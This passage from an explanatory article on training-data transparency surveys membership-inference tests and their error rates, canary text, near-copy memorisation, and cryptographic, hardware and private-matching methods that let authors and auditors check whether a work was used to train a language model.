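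|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 500 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 91 percent | 48 percent |
| 5 percent | 50 of 500 | 95 of 9,500 | 34 percent | 4.6 percent |

A negative result is weak evidence that a text wasn't used, because the test misses nine out of ten texts that were. How confident an author can be in a positive result depends on how likely use was beforehand. This gives authors another reason to want a list of scraped domains. If a novelist knows that the developer scraped the site where her book appeared, a positive result is much more convincing.

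### How well the tests work

Some early studies reported good results because the texts used in training and the unused texts came from different years. One benchmark treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as used and articles from 2023 onwards as unused. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that a program that only counted words could identify 94.7 percent of the used articles while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. The program had no access to the model, so it must have relied on differences between older and newer articles.

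Wang's team avoided this problem by testing models partway through training. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the texts already used differ only by chance from those not yet used. On Pythia, a family of open models, six published tests did no better than guessing. When set to flag 1 percent of unused texts, they flagged between 0.6 and 2.5 percent of used ones.

Tests with many reference models do better but are very expensive. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters each. They measured AUC, the chance that a test scores a random text from the training data above a random text that wasn't used. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Under ordinary training conditions, their test stayed below 0.7,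 even with 128 reference models for each model tested.

Of the 1,000 texts that this test flagged most strongly in one experiment, 287 had not been in the training data. The other 713 had, but the model was so unlikely to reproduce them that getting it to repeat even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts. So if an author prompts a chatbot for her novel a few dozen times and it doesn't reproduce any of the text, she has very little evidence about whether the developer used it.

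The cleanest experiment so far used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publishes the training data and code. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for the one-billion-parameter version. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. Ai2's original model was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions, so it was an almost perfect reference model, better than any that an outsider testing a commercial model would have.

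Even so, the test detected only 3.8 percent of documents that the model had seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A refined score raised the detection rate to 8.8 percent. With the original score, a document that tested positive would have a 79 percent chance of having been used in training if its chance before the test was 50 percent, 17 percent if it was 5 percent, and 0.8 percent if it was 0.2 percent.

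Some documents were much easier to detect. The test caught about 41 percent of scientific papers that the model had trained on four times and 79 percent of those it had trained on eight times. A widely copied bestseller is therefore easier to detect than an obscure novel that a crawler found once. The test also caught 52 percent of short posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange after a single exposure, once the team set a separate threshold for such posts. A document's position in the training stage made little difference by the end. Early documents left stronger traces at first, but later training overwrote most of their effect.

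Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran 18 tests for whether a text was in a model's training data, using OLMo 2 models of four sizes. The best test had an average AUC of only 0.68, but the more effective tests averaged about 0.9 on sets of school mathematics problems. The higher scores on mathematics are useful to a researcher who suspects that a developer trained on a well-known mathematics benchmark, but they don't help a novelist who suspects that a developer trained on their books.

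### Collections and planted text

Combining evidence from many documents makes it easier to detect that a model trained on a collection. With the almost perfect reference model, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80 percent chance of detection, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier published version of the model being tested.

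A newspaper has thousands of articles to test a model with, but it would also need similar ones that the developer couldn't have used, such as unpublished drafts. Without them, it might wrongly accuse a developer that had trained only on its competitors' articles. When one model was trained on some scientific papers, it also got better at predicting other scientific papers, and this improvement was larger than the additional improvement from training on a particular paper.

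Copyright owners can prepare for a test by planting text, a method that Shen and colleagues call canary injection. A publisher could generate 1,000 meaningless sentences, choose one at random and hide it on many of its pages. If a later model assigns that sentence a higher probability than any of the other 999, the chance of a coincidence is 1 in 1,000. The publisher doesn't need a reference model or a set of similar articles. But the developer's filters may remove the sentence, and the method doesn't work for anything published before the publisher began using it.

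### When a text is only partly in the data

All these tests assume that a text either was or wasn't in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) showed that the answer can depend on how one defines a match.

The researchers first trained language models of several sizes from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They looked for 50-token passages whose second half a model reproduced exactly when given the first half. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 passages. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model on what was left. The new model still completed about 40 percent of them.

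The model could still complete many of the passages because the data contained near-copies, such as a famous quotation with different punctuation. The team then used a much stricter filter, which also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. The new model still completed about 1 percent of them, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The team found no sign that a model had creatively reinvented a text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on an OLMo 2 model and reports that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate.

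Liu and colleagues also showed how a developer could exploit the definition. They took three texts too recent for existing models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article, and produced up to 2,000 garbled copies of each. They replaced many of the tokens in some copies with random ones and changed the capitalization of letters in others. None of the copies shared a long enough run of tokens with the original to count as a match. After further training on the copies, several models could complete the original text.

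A developer could therefore train on a disguised article and truthfully report that a search for its text found nothing. Accidental differences, such as those caused by scanning errors, translation and quotation, are probably a more common problem. A law that gives authors a right to an answer should define what counts as a match. For example, it could require developers to report any shared passage of 50 words, not only complete copies.

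### Committing to a dataset

A cryptographic commitment fixes the contents of a dataset without revealing them. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, or fingerprint. Changing one comma changes the whole code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes how a developer could use this for training data:

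1. The developer computes a fingerprint for each document. It mixes in a secret random number, so that outsiders can't guess a document and check their guess.
2. It joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a new fingerprint for each pair, then repeats this until only one is left.
3. It publishes that final fingerprint, which is 64 characters long, with the date.
4. If it later has to prove that a novel was in the dataset, it reveals the novel's random number and the neighbouring fingerprint at each level. For 10 billion documents, that means 34 fingerprints, or about one kilobyte.
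5. The novelist repeats the calculation with her own text. If she gets the published fingerprint, the novel was in the dataset.

She learns nothing about the other documents. The developer can't add or remove documents after she complains, because the final fingerprint would change. A commitment also helps with audits. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit of one model and then uses another. If the company has committed to the audited model, customers can demand proof that their answers come from it.

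However, the fingerprint doesn't show that the dataset was complete or that the developer used it. A developer could commit to a library of licensed books and also train on pirated ones. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a similar trick, training on private data first and then on the declared dataset. The method also works only for exact copies, as Shen and colleagues point out, so the novelist's proof would fail if her file had one more comma than the developer's.

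### Proving which data produced the model

To close this gap, the developer has to link the dataset to the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any procedure that convincingly establishes this link.

The most private option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing what went into it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and its model and proves that training on one produced the other. Auditors can then ask questions about the data and get answers with proofs. Without seeing any of the documents, a bias auditor could learn what share of them a given classifier labels as about women. This approach might also satisfy the AI Act's rule against sharing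 sensitive data with other parties.

The obstacle is the amount of computing required. One system took just under a second to prove each training update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving 100,000 updates of a model with 10 billion parameters would take about three years.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a proof that the finished model reaches a stated score on texts that an auditor chose. This proof requires less computation, and the amount doesn't depend on the length of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) develops a proof of this type for language models, in which the auditor sees the model's design and score but not its parameters. Such a proof can't rule out that the developer also used undeclared data.

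*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that is faster but gives weaker guarantees. A program runs alongside the training and records fingerprints of the data and the model's parameters at every update. Each entry depends on the previous one, so nobody can change the record later without being detected. The program also repeats a random selection of updates, about 1 percent in the experiments, to check that the declared data produces the recorded parameters. The person checking the record has to know the model's starting parameters, which would expose a developer that had secretly trained the model on other data first.

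This made training a model of 2 billion parameters up to 19 percent slower and increased memory use by up to 11 percent. On a training run that cost $100 million, 19 percent more computing time would cost up to $19 million. Nobody has shown what the overhead would be for the largest models.

The random checks work best against large-scale cheating. If a developer spread a pirated library over 500 updates, checking 1 percent of updates would catch at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time. If it put one novel into a single update, the checks would catch it only 1 percent of the time. The system also depends on the developer not being able to tamper with a disguised program on its own computers. It protects against a false denial ("we didn't use your book") only when the person checking can see the training data, so an author would still need an auditor with confidential access.

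### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't normally read or change. The chip signs a statement identifying the program, so outsiders can check which program is running. A developer could load its dataset into such an area with a search program that returns only yes or no, or could train the whole model there. Shen and colleagues list training in secure hardware as a direction for research.

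In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues ran language models on Nvidia's H100 chips with this protection switched on, and most typical queries slowed by less than 7 percent. Speed may therefore not be the main difficulty, although they measured the speed of answering questions, not of training.

A bigger problem is that the developer or its cloud provider has physical access to the machines. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. Secure hardware is therefore better at protecting a developer's data from a visiting auditor than at protecting the auditor from a dishonest developer. Using an independent data centre would reduce this risk.

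### Private matching

Private matching lets two parties find out whether they hold the same item without showing each other anything else. A novelist checking for her book would use software to compute a fingerprint of its text and scramble it with a secret key. The developer would scramble the result again with its own key and send it back. She would remove her scrambling and look for the result in the developer's list of fingerprints of its training texts, each scrambled with the developer's key. The developer never sees her text, and she can't read the other entries.

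This is already practical on a large scale. Since 2019, Google has used a similar method to let people check their passwords against more than 4 billion leaked logins. A list of 10 billion documents would take about 320 gigabytes, but the developer could divide it into 65,000 groups, so each person would download only about 5 megabytes.

Finding quotations would take more storage. If each document had 500 words and the developer made a fingerprint of every run of 50 words, the list would grow to more than 140 terabytes. A company that trains large models could still afford to store that much, though perhaps a small company could not.

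Private matching would also let safety evaluators check whether their test questions had leaked into the training data, without showing the developer the questions. But an employer who had the text of someone's medical post could run the same search. The developer could also leave documents off the list, unless an auditor compared the list with a commitment or a training record.

### What complete access allows

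With OLMo, outsiders don't need this cryptography, because they can search the data themselves. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answer with trillions of tokens of training text within seconds. It uses an index of the whole dataset to find the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the data, then ranks the documents containing them by relevance. A user who doubts a date in an answer can read the documents where the same sentence appeared, although a match doesn't prove that the model got the date from them.

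Open data also lets researchers establish that a text was absent from the training data. Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 terabytes of OLMo's data for overlaps before choosing their documents. Neither they nor Shi and colleagues could have measured error rates so reliably on a closed model, since they wouldn't have known which documents it was trained on. Anyone who wants to use membership tests on closed models in court therefore depends on open models to show how often the tests are wrong.

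Even OLMoTrace misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that it did much worse than another search method on longer code snippets with renamed variables. The renaming broke the matches into short pieces that many other files shared.

Ai2 can offer this tool because it has already published the data, so everyone has the same access, including competitors and people looking for someone's medical history. Few commercial developers would accept that, and they have a good reason to refuse when the data includes private information.

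### Which conflicts remain

Private matching and zero-knowledge proofs could do the most to ease the conflict between readers. The sister in Ghent could find out whether a developer had used her forum post without the developer publishing the forum's name. An auditor could confirm that a filter had run on the whole dataset without anyone publishing a list of dangerous virology papers.

They help less with timing. A commitment lets an auditor examine the same dataset years later, but it gives the sister no warning of a crawl while she can still opt out. A proof also can't show that a copy was lawful, or why the developer chose one source and rejected another.

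Mathematical proofs of what was in the training data could worsen the conflict over liability. A proof that the data included a novel would be excellent evidence for its author's lawyer, who can do very little with a vague summary. Developers that fear lawsuits will probably offer proofs only when a work was not in the data, unless a law requires them to answer either way.

Publishing a dated commitment would be an easy duty to start with. Computing fingerprints for 50 terabytes of text takes about a day on a single processor core, and the published commitment would reveal nothing by itself. The developer would have to keep the individual fingerprints and random numbers, but it could delete the texts, as EU copyright law encourages it to do. It could still prove years later that a particular novel had been in the dataset, if a court ordered it to and the author supplied an identical copy.
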